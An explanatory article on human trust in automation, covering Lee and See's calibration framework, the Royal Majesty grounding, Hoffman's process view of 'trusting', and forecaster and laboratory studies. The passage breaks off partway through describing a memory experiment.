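# Trust in automation as a process of trusting

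## What do researchers mean by trust in automation, reliance and calibration?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the applied science of how people work with machines. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot, a fire alarm or a chatbot. Researchers became interested in trust because people often depend on such machines where they should not, or leave good ones switched off. Most of this research treats trust as an attitude that can be stronger or weaker. In *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009) proposed speaking of "trusting" instead of "trust", because a person's trust in a given machine keeps changing. Robert Hoffman is a psychologist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and his co-authors include the human factors researchers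 John Lee and David Woods. Their field, cognitive systems engineering, studies people and machines as one work system, including how that system adapts to events its designers did not plan for. Understanding their proposal requires knowing the older vocabulary, much of which Lee helped to write.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows what that vocabulary is for. On June 10, 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work builds on, cite the grounding as a case of people trusting a machine when they should not have. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its *Safety Recommendation*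 to the Coast Guard, the antenna cable of the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver came loose 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the switch, and the map display kept showing the ship on its planned track. Lee and See say the ship drifted for 24 hours, but the NTSB's times imply about 33.

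The bridge had a second, radio-based positioning system. In the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the second officer testified that he did not usually check the GPS against it. On the last evening, the lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from that traffic lane, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment.

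The opposite failure, relying too little on automation, gets less news coverage. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen pictures, and they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even after the experimenters told some students that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% of those students chose their own answers.

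### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that some agent will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. The agent can be a person or a machine, such as a parking sensor. Someone who never drives has no occasion to trust or distrust the sensor, because none of her goals depends on it.

Other writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, a willingness to act, or the act itself. Lee and See separate these meanings using Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Judging by their testimony, the officers on the Royal Majesty believed that GPS was better than the other instruments. Trust was the attitude that grew from this belief. It led them to intend to navigate by GPS, and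 they then plotted GPS positions every hour with no independent check. Only this behavior is reliance. Investigators can document reliance from charts and testimony, but the NTSB had to be more tentative about the officers' trust, writing that they "may have believed" a second source of position unnecessary.

An attitude in this sense involves feeling as well as judgment. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of the fire. He felt uncomfortable once computerized controls had taken him away from both, though he did not suggest that the controls worked badly.

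People can rely on a machine they don't trust, or trust one and not use it. For example, a driver whose phone has twice sent her down the wrong road may still follow its next instruction, half expecting another mistake, because she is late in an unfamiliar city with no map and nobody to ask. On a short trip at home, she may fully trust the same program but leave it off because typing in the address isn't worth the trouble. Lee and See describe an industrial version of the second case, in which operators trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. The first case is harder to label. Hoffman and colleagues speak of "swift trust" when urgent circumstances force a person to take a machine's actions as correct, but by Lee and See's definition, some of that is reliance with very little trust.

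Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people who trust automation rely on it. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, the students explained in writing why they had bet on their own answers, and only 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. People's stated reasons are weak evidence of their real ones, but most of the students did not report the distrust that an observer might have inferred from their bets alone.

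Trustworthiness is how well a machine actually performs a given task in given conditions. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, complains that people often confuse it with the user's trust. He lists properties of the machine that engineers could in principle measure, such as statistical reliability, robustness when the task varies, and how clearly the machine reveals what it is doing. Which properties matter depends on the job. For the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor, almost only reliability matters, whereas a buyer may return a reliable coffee maker because its instructions are confusing.

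Trust can also change when trustworthiness does not. Lee and See cite an experiment on warning systems by James Bliss and colleagues. False alarms normally make people slower to respond, but a rumor that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the alarm itself had not changed.

Researchers agree less on these terms than their definitions suggest. Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there seemed to be a consensus on what trust is, but they listed aspects of an attitude, an attribution, an expectation, a feeling or belief, an intention and a personality trait. A description that broad leaves most choices about the definition open, and ten years later Sheridan found no consensual definition. The choice with the largest practical consequences is probably to separate trust from reliance.

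### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for bad reliance come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who run the system. The Royal Majesty case involved misuse by the officers and arguably some abuse by whoever set up the bridge.

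Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and sounds wrongly in only 1% of fault-free hours. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the alarm will sound correctly once and falsely about 100 times in that period. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 99% of the time but will miss the real fault.

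Whether people misuse or disuse automation can depend on the situation. In another experiment with the terrain photographs, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the detector's verdict before they answered. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so following bad advice did more harm than ignoring good advice. Some of those errors would have happened without any detector, so 0.27 overstates the misuse. Even so, the order of events seems to have led students to rely on the detector when they saw its verdict before answering and to reject it when they made the choice about coupons afterwards, though that choice was also a different kind of decision.

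When a person and a machine perform poorly together, the result alone does not show which failure caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, had a median score of 76%. Those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be disuse, or they may equally have written poor prompts. The trial did not test either explanation.

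### What carries over from trust between people

Much of this thinking began with trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to make itself vulnerable to what another party does. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, even if it cannot monitor or control the other. They distinguish this willingness to take a risk from actually taking one. They also separate trust from cooperation, since an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or if he has no alternative. Predictability is not enough for trust either, because employees will not want to bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes whoever delivers it.

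Lee and See define trust as an attitude that may lead to a willingness to rely, rather than as the willingness itself. They argue that researchers who define trust as an intention or an act will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

A deeper difficulty in applying the definition to machines is that Mayer and colleagues restrict it to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Sheridan omits this restriction and credits them with a definition about being vulnerable to "the actions of a machine". Trust between people depends heavily on motives such as loyalty and benevolence, but Lee and See point out that automation has only its designers' intentions and none of its own. The relation between a person and a machine is also not mutual, whereas two colleagues each know that the other is judging them, and this affects how both behave.

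Lee and See report an experiment that shows the difference. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, where they could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when people thought they were delegating to a machine. When they thought it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they appeared.

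Sheridan expects trust in machines to become more like trust in another person as machines become more intelligent. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying findings about trust between people to machines. The condition set by Mayer and colleagues concerns what the truster perceives, so a user who believes a chatbot acts from motives would meet it, whether or not the chatbot has any.

Research on trust between people also describes a propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust that someone brings to a relationship before having any evidence. The data do not support equating this readiness with gullibility. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

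### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See explain it with a graph that has since become standard. The horizontal axis shows the machine's capability, the vertical axis shows the person's trust, and a diagonal line marks where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, where a person expects more than the machine can deliver, and Lee and See expect this to lead to misuse. Points below the line represent distrust, which they link to disuse. These are only tendencies, because other factors also affect reliance.

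Trust and capability are usually measured on different scales, although the picture assumes they share one. A trust rating of five out of seven, for example, has no obvious equivalent in percent correct. One solution is to define trust as the reliability a person predicts for the machine in a given situation, as Marvin Cohen and colleagues did in a model that Dzindolet and colleagues describe. Both axes then show probabilities, but this definition leaves out the feeling that Lee and See consider central to trust.

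Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A machine might be right 50% of the time in bad conditions, 70% in ordinary ones and 95% in good ones, while its user predicts 70%, 72% and 75%. The user's average prediction is almost exactly correct, yet the user overtrusts the machine by 20 points when conditions are bad and distrusts it by 20 when they are good. On the graph, this trust is a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal once. Trust can therefore be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in most of the situations that matter.

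Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity. An officer on the Royal Majesty whose trust had functional specificity might have kept trusting the autopilot to steer while doubting the position it got from the receiver. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability, including those caused by conditions around it, such as bad weather.

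When the ship left Bermuda, its officers may well have been close to the graph's diagonal, since their system had a record of high accuracy and strong trust in it was reasonable. When the cable came loose, the system's capability fell but the officers' trust did not, so their point on the graph moved sideways into overtrust. Little prompted them to reconsider. The receiver showed two short codes, one of which every watch officer testified he had not seen, and the central console switched from satellite positions to estimated ones with no perceptible sign. Hoffman and colleagues state as a general rule that people come to trust or mistrust a machine without good grounds when they cannot see what governs its activity.

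The graph has no axis for time. Each point shows one person's trust in one machine at one moment, and a trust scale (a questionnaire whose ratings add up to a score) filled in at the end of a voyage would give a single point for the whole trip. Hoffman and colleagues describe calibration as finding the right shifts within a "constantly morphing space", which differs from aiming at a fixed line.

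## What does it mean to say that trusting is a process?

The 2009 essay in which Hoffman and colleagues proposed the word "trusting" is mostly about computer security. Attackers find a way into a network, security staff close it, and the attackers look for another. A skilled intruder may even keep the network running smoothly so that he can alter its data unnoticed. People who depend on such a network for their work cannot decide once and for all whether to trust it, since it may be sound one month and corrupt the next while looking the same on the screen. Hoffman and colleagues thought better patches would never be enough, and that researchers should also study how people manage their trust in a system while they use it.

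Researchers who think of trusting as an activity, rather than of trust as a quantity, ask what a person currently expects of the machine, for which tasks and on what grounds, and what would change her mind, instead of how much trust she has. The case for this view rests on four premises. Hoffman and colleagues do not separate them, but they are worth separating because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

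### Four premises

The first premise is that one person has many trust relations with one machine. Hoffman and colleagues call trust a "family of relations". People can trust a machine's information, trust it with something valuable, or trust it to act, and trusting it in one way doesn't guarantee trusting it in the others. Someone may believe the balance in her banking app and still refuse to let the app pay her bills. People who assess a machine therefore often end up with a list of jobs they will count on it for rather than an overall verdict. Research on trust between people gives this some support. Lee and See cite a 1997 study by Couch and Jones that found no reliable relation between how much people trust others in general and how much they trust a specific partner.

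Second, each of these relations depends on the circumstances. A voice assistant that understands its owner in a quiet kitchen may fail when the extractor fan is on, and a sensible owner expects this. Hoffman and colleagues hold that trust always depends on context, even when it appears constant. An owner who has only used the assistant in a quiet kitchen would seem to trust it regardless of noise, because the kitchen has never been noisy when they used it.

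Third, each relation changes as events occur and as the person learns how the machine's outputs turned out. Hoffman and colleagues compare trust to common ground, the shared understanding that two people have to keep repairing as they talk. Mistrust also has to be maintained, and people can maintain it long after its cause has gone. This premise is hard to test as it stands, because Hoffman and colleagues say that trust is dynamic but can be "temporarily stable". Finding that someone's trust had not changed for a year would therefore not refute them. Testing the premise requires predictions about which events change trust and how quickly, which researchers have tried to supply through laboratory experiments.

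The fourth premise concerns whether trust has good grounds. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish four states, since trust and distrust can each be justified or unjustified. They associate unjustified trust with novices, who sometimes assume that computers are infallible. Novices can adapt to a human teacher who makes mistakes, but they get stuck when a computer's feedback seems wrong, so they need help learning to doubt it. Hoffman and colleagues associate unjustified distrust with experienced practitioners, who can become so jaded that they distrust tools that work. These practitioners need evidence that a tool deserves more trust.

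Given the first two premises, one user can also be in all four states at once. Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper, uses software that reads photographed receipts. She accepts the totals from printed receipts, which are nearly always right, and retypes those from handwritten receipts, which the software often misreads. She accepts the dates, unaware that the software swaps day and month on foreign receipts. She recalculates every currency conversion by hand because an older program got them wrong, although this one gets them right. Telling Ana to trust the software more would save her time on conversions but make her even less likely to catch the wrong dates. Telling her to trust it less would have the opposite effects.

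Ana could accept the same things and check the same things for twenty years. Her trust would then consist of many relations, each with its own conditions and some without good grounds, but it would not be a process. Only the third premise makes it a process, so the case for the word "trusting" depends mainly on evidence that trust changes.

### Seven kinds of trust

Hoffman and colleagues list seven kinds of trust that a person can have in a machine or in another person. They define each by how the person takes the machine's actions and how certain she is that it will do what she wants. The everyday examples below do not come from their essay.

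| Kind of trust | How the person takes the machine's actions | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, or faith | As correct, with certainty | A shopper adds up his bill on a calculator and never thinks of checking the sum. |
| Skeptical trust | Some of them as possibly correct | A student treats a chatbot's reading list as a set of leads and looks up each book in the library catalog. |
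| Circumscribed trust | As correct for the time being, or for one class of functions | A cook relies on her oven's timer but uses her own thermometer. |
| Contingent trust | As correct, depending on the circumstances | A cyclist believes the speed on his satellite-based bike computer except under dense trees. |
| Antitrust | Some as possibly correct, but with certainty that the machine will fail and need a workaround | An office worker emails herself a copy of every file because she is sure the shared drive will lose it. |
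| Swift trust | As correct, because an emergency leaves no alternative | A bystander follows the spoken instructions of a defibrillator he has never seen before. |
| Swift antitrust | Any of them as possibly wrong, with certainty that the machine will mislead | A customer learns that criminals have broken into his bank's website and stops believing anything on it, including his balance. |

The list classifies trust by several criteria. Unconditional and skeptical trust differ in how certain the person is. Circumscribed and contingent trust differ in where the person draws the limits, while the two swift kinds differ in how the attitude arose. Someone can therefore have more than one kind at a time. The bystander's trust in the defibrillator is swift, and also circumscribed because it covers one function for a few minutes.

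Some of the boundaries are also unclear. Skeptical trust and antitrust differ only in whether the person is certain of trouble, since in both the person thinks that some of the machine's actions may be right. Hoffman and colleagues also use "antitrust" in two senses. In their table it means certainty that the technology will fail, whether or not it actually will, but in another passage they equate it with unjustified mistrust. If the shared drive does lose files every week, the office worker has antitrust in the first sense but not the second. That other passage also equates skeptical trust with justified trust, although people can be needlessly skeptical of a machine that is nearly always right.

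The definitions also differ between people and machines, in ways that fit the same essay's warning against treating machines as people. Antitrust toward a person means taking everything she says as false and potentially misleading, while antitrust toward a machine allows that some of its actions may be correct. Swift antitrust toward a person follows events that reveal her real intentions. Because a machine has no intentions, the definition for machines mentions only wrong and misleading output.

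These kinds are probably more useful for describing what a user expects at a particular moment than for sorting users into types. In her first week with the receipt software, Ana sends whole batches to her clients unread. Hoffman and colleagues classify a novice's belief that computers are infallible as unjustified swift trust. Then a client complains that a $19 lunch has become a $79 lunch, and Ana starts checking every line, which is skeptical trust. After a month she notices that nearly all the errors come from handwritten receipts, so she stops checking the printed ones, and her trust becomes circumscribed. Later she traces the few remaining errors to faded paper and begins to look at each receipt before deciding whether to check the result, which makes her trust contingent.

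In April, with 400 receipts left on the night before a tax deadline, Ana accepts all of the software's figures. In June an update makes the software read commas as decimal points, so a hotel bill of $1,250 becomes $1.25. She finds the error in three accounts in one morning and retypes every figure for the rest of the week, including those the update did not affect. The company then explains which receipts were at risk and releases a fix. Ana returns to contingent trust with a new condition. After each update, she runs a dozen old receipts through the software and checks the results against figures she knows are right.

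The quality of the software changed only in June, when the update broke it and the correction repaired it. Most of the other changes came from what Ana learned. The change in April came from the deadline and was mostly a change in reliance, because she expected as many errors as before but had no time to look for them. Hoffman and colleagues point out that sometimes only a person who is relying on a machine can see how well it performs. If Ana had uninstalled the software in June, she would never have seen that the correction worked, and she would have continued to mistrust the software after it was repaired.

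Hoffman and colleagues also suggest, based on research on online transactions, that trust may be stronger after a breakdown and repair than if nothing had gone wrong. Ana has better grounds for trust in August than she had in May because she now tests each update, though she may not trust the software more.

The table includes no rules for moving between the kinds. The essay's closest equivalent is its remark that swift trust can be prominent early in a relationship and that contingent trust develops as people use a machine in different circumstances. Ana's story fits that remark, but she could have, for instance, gone straight to antitrust after the $79 lunch and stayed there.

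### What weather forecasters said about their tools

Weather forecasters are good people to ask about trusting machines because they compare several computer models that often disagree, and they usually learn within a day or two which was closest. Hoffman and colleagues report, as their main example of antitrust, that many expert forecasters immediately answered "Never!" when interviewers asked whether they trusted their technology.

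The answer comes from a project to preserve knowledge of the local weather that the Navy would otherwise lose when people retired or moved on. Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues (2006), in *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters*, worked with forecasters and other Navy weather staff at Whiting Field, near Pensacola in Florida, and recorded their knowledge as concept maps, diagrams that link one idea to another. In the 2009 essay, Hoffman and colleagues say only that the answer came "frequently". They don't report how many people heard the question or how many answered this way. The answer is hard to take literally, because forecasting depends on radar, satellites and computer models, and people who use them every day must rely on them in some sense. They may have meant that they never accept an output without checking it, which would be closer to skeptical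 trust.

Hoffman's interview forms contain better questions than "Do you trust your technology?" In the procedure described in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a manual on studying how experts think, the expert first recounts a recent case. The interviewer builds a timeline and asks for corrections, and they then go through it step by step. The interviewer asks when the expert looked at any guidance (forecasters' word for the output of models and similar tools), how she knew whether she could trust it, how she decided which guidance to trust, and whether she had to modify it. Another form asks about times when the expert's judgment conflicted with the equipment. Such questions bring out details that the general question cannot. They are also based on the assumption that trust varies from case to case, so an interviewer who uses them is unlikely to find an expert with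 one fixed level of trust.

One forecaster in Hoffman's research had her own way of predicting when fog would lift. She counted how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she still couldn't see the tenth floor at 10 a.m., she expected that pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that nobody would allow such a rule in a formal operating procedure, but it gave the forecaster a check that did not depend on any instrument. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had a similar check in the lookouts' reports, but he failed to act on them.

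A later study by a different group, *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), is much better documented. Between October 2021 and May 2022, the researchers interviewed 16 forecasters from different offices of the US National Weather Service (NWS) for about an hour and a half each. Half of the forecasters had at least 16 years of experience in the service. One said that experienced forecasters build up a mental "catalog or library" of which model will probably do better in which kind of weather. Another had a favorite model and knew its weaknesses well enough to adjust for them. A third would not believe in a model just because of a white paper or a colleague's recommendation, and had to try it a few times first.

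Some forecasters tested tools more systematically. One ran small case studies of summer storms to check how well the models did. Another described going back after a storm, when time allowed, to see whether a new tool would have helped. Forecasters also differed in how much they needed to understand a model. One would "latch on" to any model that performed well, without needing to know what was in it. Another refused to believe in a black box (a model whose workings the user cannot see) without first understanding it and seeing it in action, but cared less about its workings after coming to trust it.

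Cains and colleagues then showed each forecaster one of two experimental AI tools. One predicted what type of storm would form, and the other predicted the chance of severe hail. After reading a short introduction, the forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the seven people who saw the hail tool declined to give one because they felt they knew too little. All the forecasters then read six more pieces of information and sorted each by whether it raised their estimate of the tool's trustworthiness, lowered it or made no difference. Figures on how well past predictions had matched the weather raised it for 14 of the 16. Learning who had built the tool raised it for 11 and made no difference to the other five.

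The forecasters reacted differently to the same information about the storm tool, depending on what else they knew. The developers had trained the tool on the output of one weather model and then applied it to the output of another. Of the nine forecasters who read about this, four came to trust the tool more, two came to trust it less, and three did not change their minds. Those who trusted it less were worried that it had not been trained on data from the second model. Some of the others knew the second model well and thought the predicted storms were in sensible places.

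Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters judge trustworthiness through a process that takes time. The forecasters' descriptions of their habits support this, and the paper includes enough quotations for readers to judge for themselves. But each forecaster took part in a single interview about a tool that was new to them, so the researchers did not observe the months of trying, checking and correcting that the forecasters described. Judgments did change during the sorting exercise, but within one sitting and in response to information the researchers had selected. Observing the whole process would require following the same forecasters from their first look at a tool through at least one storm season.

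### Making sense of the weather and the radar together

In his 2013 paper *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation*, Hoffman tried to explain what such experts are doing. He wrote that nobody had joined existing models of trust, which covered how people judge a machine, with models of expert reasoning, which covered how people do their jobs. He combined two models from research on macrocognition, the study of how people think in complicated real work. He had developed one with the psychologist Gary Klein and Brian Moon, and the other was Klein's.

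The Data/Frame model describes how people make sense of a situation. A frame is an account, such as "a cold front will arrive this afternoon", that connects a person's observations. The frame affects which data she looks for, and the data can lead her to question the frame. She may then explain away the data that don't fit and keep the frame, or she may replace it. A surprise often triggers this process, but the process has no fixed beginning, because a person can only be surprised if she already expects something.

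The other model, Flexecution (from "flexible execution"), describes how people replan. In much of AI research, planning means searching for a series of actions that will reach a known goal, with the possible situations defined in advance. Klein argued that people working on messy problems change their plans as they carry them out, and often work out their goals along the way.

People who work through machines do two kinds of sensemaking and two kinds of replanning, one for the task and one for the machine. A forecaster has to make sense of both the weather and the radar she uses to see it, and she has to keep revising both her forecast and her way of using the radar. Hoffman locates trust in the interaction between the two kinds of sensemaking, and reliance in the interaction between the two kinds of replanning.

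Suppose the radar shows heavy rain over a valley on a morning when the forecaster expects dry weather. Either her forecast is wrong or the radar is picking up something other than rain. She remembers that the beam sometimes reflects off the hills there when cool air lies near the ground, and a satellite image shows no cloud. She keeps her forecast, issues no warning, and stops trusting the radar over that valley for the morning. She checks the valley by satellite and still uses the radar for the coast. Her trust in the radar changed while she was working out the weather, and it changed only for one place and a few hours. If the satellite had shown a tall cloud, she would have changed her forecast and trusted the radar as before.

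The model explains why experts find it hard to say how much they trust a tool, which is an advantage over treating trust as one more influence on behavior. In the valley example, the forecaster asks herself what is over the valley, not how much she trusts the radar, and her opinion of the radar is part of her answer.

The evidence for the model is thin. Hoffman went back to the records of forecasters' reasoning from the Pensacola project and described them in the model's terms. He found that forecasters tended to question a frame before they preserved it, as the model predicts. He also found "instances" in which they made major revisions to their plans because they justifiably mistrusted the technology, and "many cases" in which they were working out what their tools meant, especially the radar. The paper gives no counts, not even of the forecasters or records he used. His 2005 manual has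 a section on verifying codes, but the paper doesn't report any check on whether a second person would have coded the records the same way.

One of the findings is also nearly true by definition. Preserving a frame means keeping it despite some doubt, so some questioning nearly always has to come first. A stronger test would give independent coders records from several kinds of work and check whether the model predicted what people did next better than a simpler model, such as one in which trust rises after a success and falls after a failure.

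Hoffman suggests that stopping to think about the radar may not make forecasters worse at thinking about the weather, at least if they are experts. In the records, the two kinds of thinking seemed to "mesh seamlessly", though he adds that this hypothesis needs further study. Someone who has just started using a radar might well think less effectively about the weather while thinking about the radar.

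### Active exploration for trusting

If trust comes partly from working out what a machine can do, then a user can deliberately probe the machine to learn when she can rely on it. In another 2013 essay, Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink called this "active exploration for trusting". Ana does this when she runs old receipts through each update, and so does the forecaster who tries out models on past summer storms.

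Hoffman and colleagues proposed a "Cognitive Vacuum Law", under which workers who lack the information for a satisfying explanation of a machine's behavior will make one up. Telling users little therefore won't prevent them from developing trust or mistrust. Another law in the same essay is that work systems embody their designers' goals and agendas, so a user who wants to know when to rely on a machine may need to learn what its designers wanted it for as well as how it works.

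The survey that the 16 forecasters filled in before their interviews with Cains and colleagues suggests what a design needs to support exploration. The forecasters rated 20 features of forecasting tools as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it in daily work. At least half considered it essential in both situations to compare the tool's output with observations. The same was true of knowing how the tool fails and of seeing which inputs had produced a given output. Most also wanted to examine the tool's predictions for past cases while learning it. Past cases are especially useful for exploring, because the user already knows what happened and nobody gets hurt if the tool is wrong.

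The process of trusting also takes time. Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that they had far too much information and little chance to look into the details, especially during dangerous weather. One wanted training before the season to explain how the storm tool produced its probabilities, and did not need that explanation on the day of a storm. A design that offers explanations and test cases only during an urgent decision offers them when the user has little time to examine them. People who had no chance to explore the tool beforehand will have to rely on swift trust.

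Exploration can also be harder or more dangerous than it is for the forecasters. They are experts who can recognize a wrong answer, and they soon find out whether they were right. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and may never find out which it was. Some machines are also too dangerous to test in use. A pilot can't test an autopilot's limits with passengers on board, so she needs a simulator, and what she learns there is only as reliable as the simulator. Someone else will have to do much of the exploring for users like these, who must then decide whether to trust the reported results.

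### How much of the argument was new?

Much of the 2009 essay's account of how trust in a machine changes comes from Lee's earlier work with See. The central diagram in Lee and See (2004) runs from beliefs through trust to reliance, then loops back, because the machine's display shows the person how it is performing and so shapes her beliefs again. They write that trust also depends on its own history and on the person's situation, organization and culture, among other things.

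Lee and See also allowed for many trust relations with one machine. Circumscribed trust, when it covers only one class of functions, is what they call functional specificity, and contingent trust is close to their temporal specificity. In their account, a person can overtrust one function of a machine while distrusting another, as Ana does. All four premises were therefore available by 2004, at least in outline.

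Older work had looked at more than whether trust rises or falls. Lee and See draw on a 1985 study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who argued that the grounds for trust change as a relationship develops. People first base their trust on whether they can predict what a partner will do, later on whether the partner is dependable, and finally on faith. Shoshana Zuboff found a similar progression in 1988 among workers adapting to new technology, who moved from trial and error to understanding how the technology worked and then to faith.

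Hoffman complained in 2013 that models of trust typically treat it as a state and aim to predict its level, and he cited Lee and See's model as an example. This criticism is only partly fair to Lee and See. Their loop has no end point, and they describe several grounds on which trust can rest. But their well-known graph has a single axis for trust, from low to high, and the kinds of trust in the 2009 table do not fit on one axis. When Ana moved from skeptical to circumscribed trust, she began to accept printed receipts without checking them but kept checking the handwritten ones. "More trust" describes this poorly, because the terms on which she accepted the software's output had changed.

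The table also treats faith differently. Rempel and colleagues and Zuboff place faith last, after long acquaintance. Hoffman and colleagues repeat the idea that trust can grow into a more stable faith, but they regard any stability as temporary. They also describe novices who believe from the start that computers are infallible.

Researchers who prefer to measure trust in experiments have also come to emphasize how much it varies. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in Automation*, covered 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. They sorted the variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on the setting, and learned trust comes from experience with a system. The situational and learned layers cover much of what Hoffman and colleagues mean by context and change.

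The dispositional layer fits less easily with the idea of trusting as an activity, because it stays much the same. Lee and See report that scores on a well-known scale of trust in other people had a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. This moderate stability is consistent with the claim that a person's trust in a given machine changes, but it means that two users who see the same machine succeed and fail may start from different levels of trust. A full account of trusting would have to include this difference. Hoffman and colleagues mention personality as one aspect of trust but do not develop the idea much.

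We can't tell from Hoff and Bashir's review whether Hoffman was right about experts. They included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and researchers measured how trust, or trust-related behavior, varied with something else. Interviews like those with the forecasters would not have qualified, regardless of how much they revealed about how people check their tools.

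Hoffman mostly added an account of the user's own part in changing her trust. In Lee and See's diagram, information reaches the user through the machine's display and through reputation and gossip. The closest precedent is Zuboff's account of workers who learned by trial and error, but Hoffman treated such testing as a normal part of skilled work, done while the expert is trying to understand the weather or whatever else the job is about, and he asked designers to support it. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed describe working in much this way. Hoffman's more specific claims, that trust arises from the interplay of two kinds of sensemaking and that experts can attend to both with little effort, still rest on one reanalysis without numbers.

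## How does trust change as people use a machine?

The weather forecasters described their years of trying out tools from memory. Experiments can measure how much a person's trust changes after a particular event. Researchers typically give volunteers a machine that works well for a while, make it fail at a chosen moment, and ask for a trust rating after every trial. The results support Hoffman's claim that trust in a machine changes with experience, but they also show that trust often stabilizes and that a few people's trust hardly changes.

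### Running a pasteurization plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray that later researchers still treat as a starting point. Volunteers ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after both faults.

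According to *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), trust kept declining for a while after a fault and then recovered gradually. Gao and Lee call this inertia. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with a simulated plant of the same kind. In one, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. An operator's trust therefore reflects the last few trials as well as the latest one. Lee and Moray built this into a time series model that predicts trust from the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred.

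Trust alone did not predict whether operators would use the automatic controls. An operator who thinks poorly of an automatic pump may still leave it on if she thinks even less of her own skill at running it. Lee therefore asked people to rate their self-confidence in manual control as well as their trust. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's standing bias toward automatic or manual control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The next experiment gave a similar result with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes toward automation.

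Those percentages don't measure the effect of trust alone, because the bias term lets the model fit each person separately. According to Gao and Lee, the version that Lee and Moray published in 1994 also based its predictions on how much the person had already been using automatic control. People who seldom change modes are easy to predict from what they did last time, regardless of how much they trust the machine.

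### After each success or failure

Lee and Moray's volunteers faced only two pump faults, too few to show what a typical failure does. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with many more failures. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write for four minutes about four famous people to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. A computer aid then recommended one of the two. Participants gave their final answers, learned whether those answers were correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

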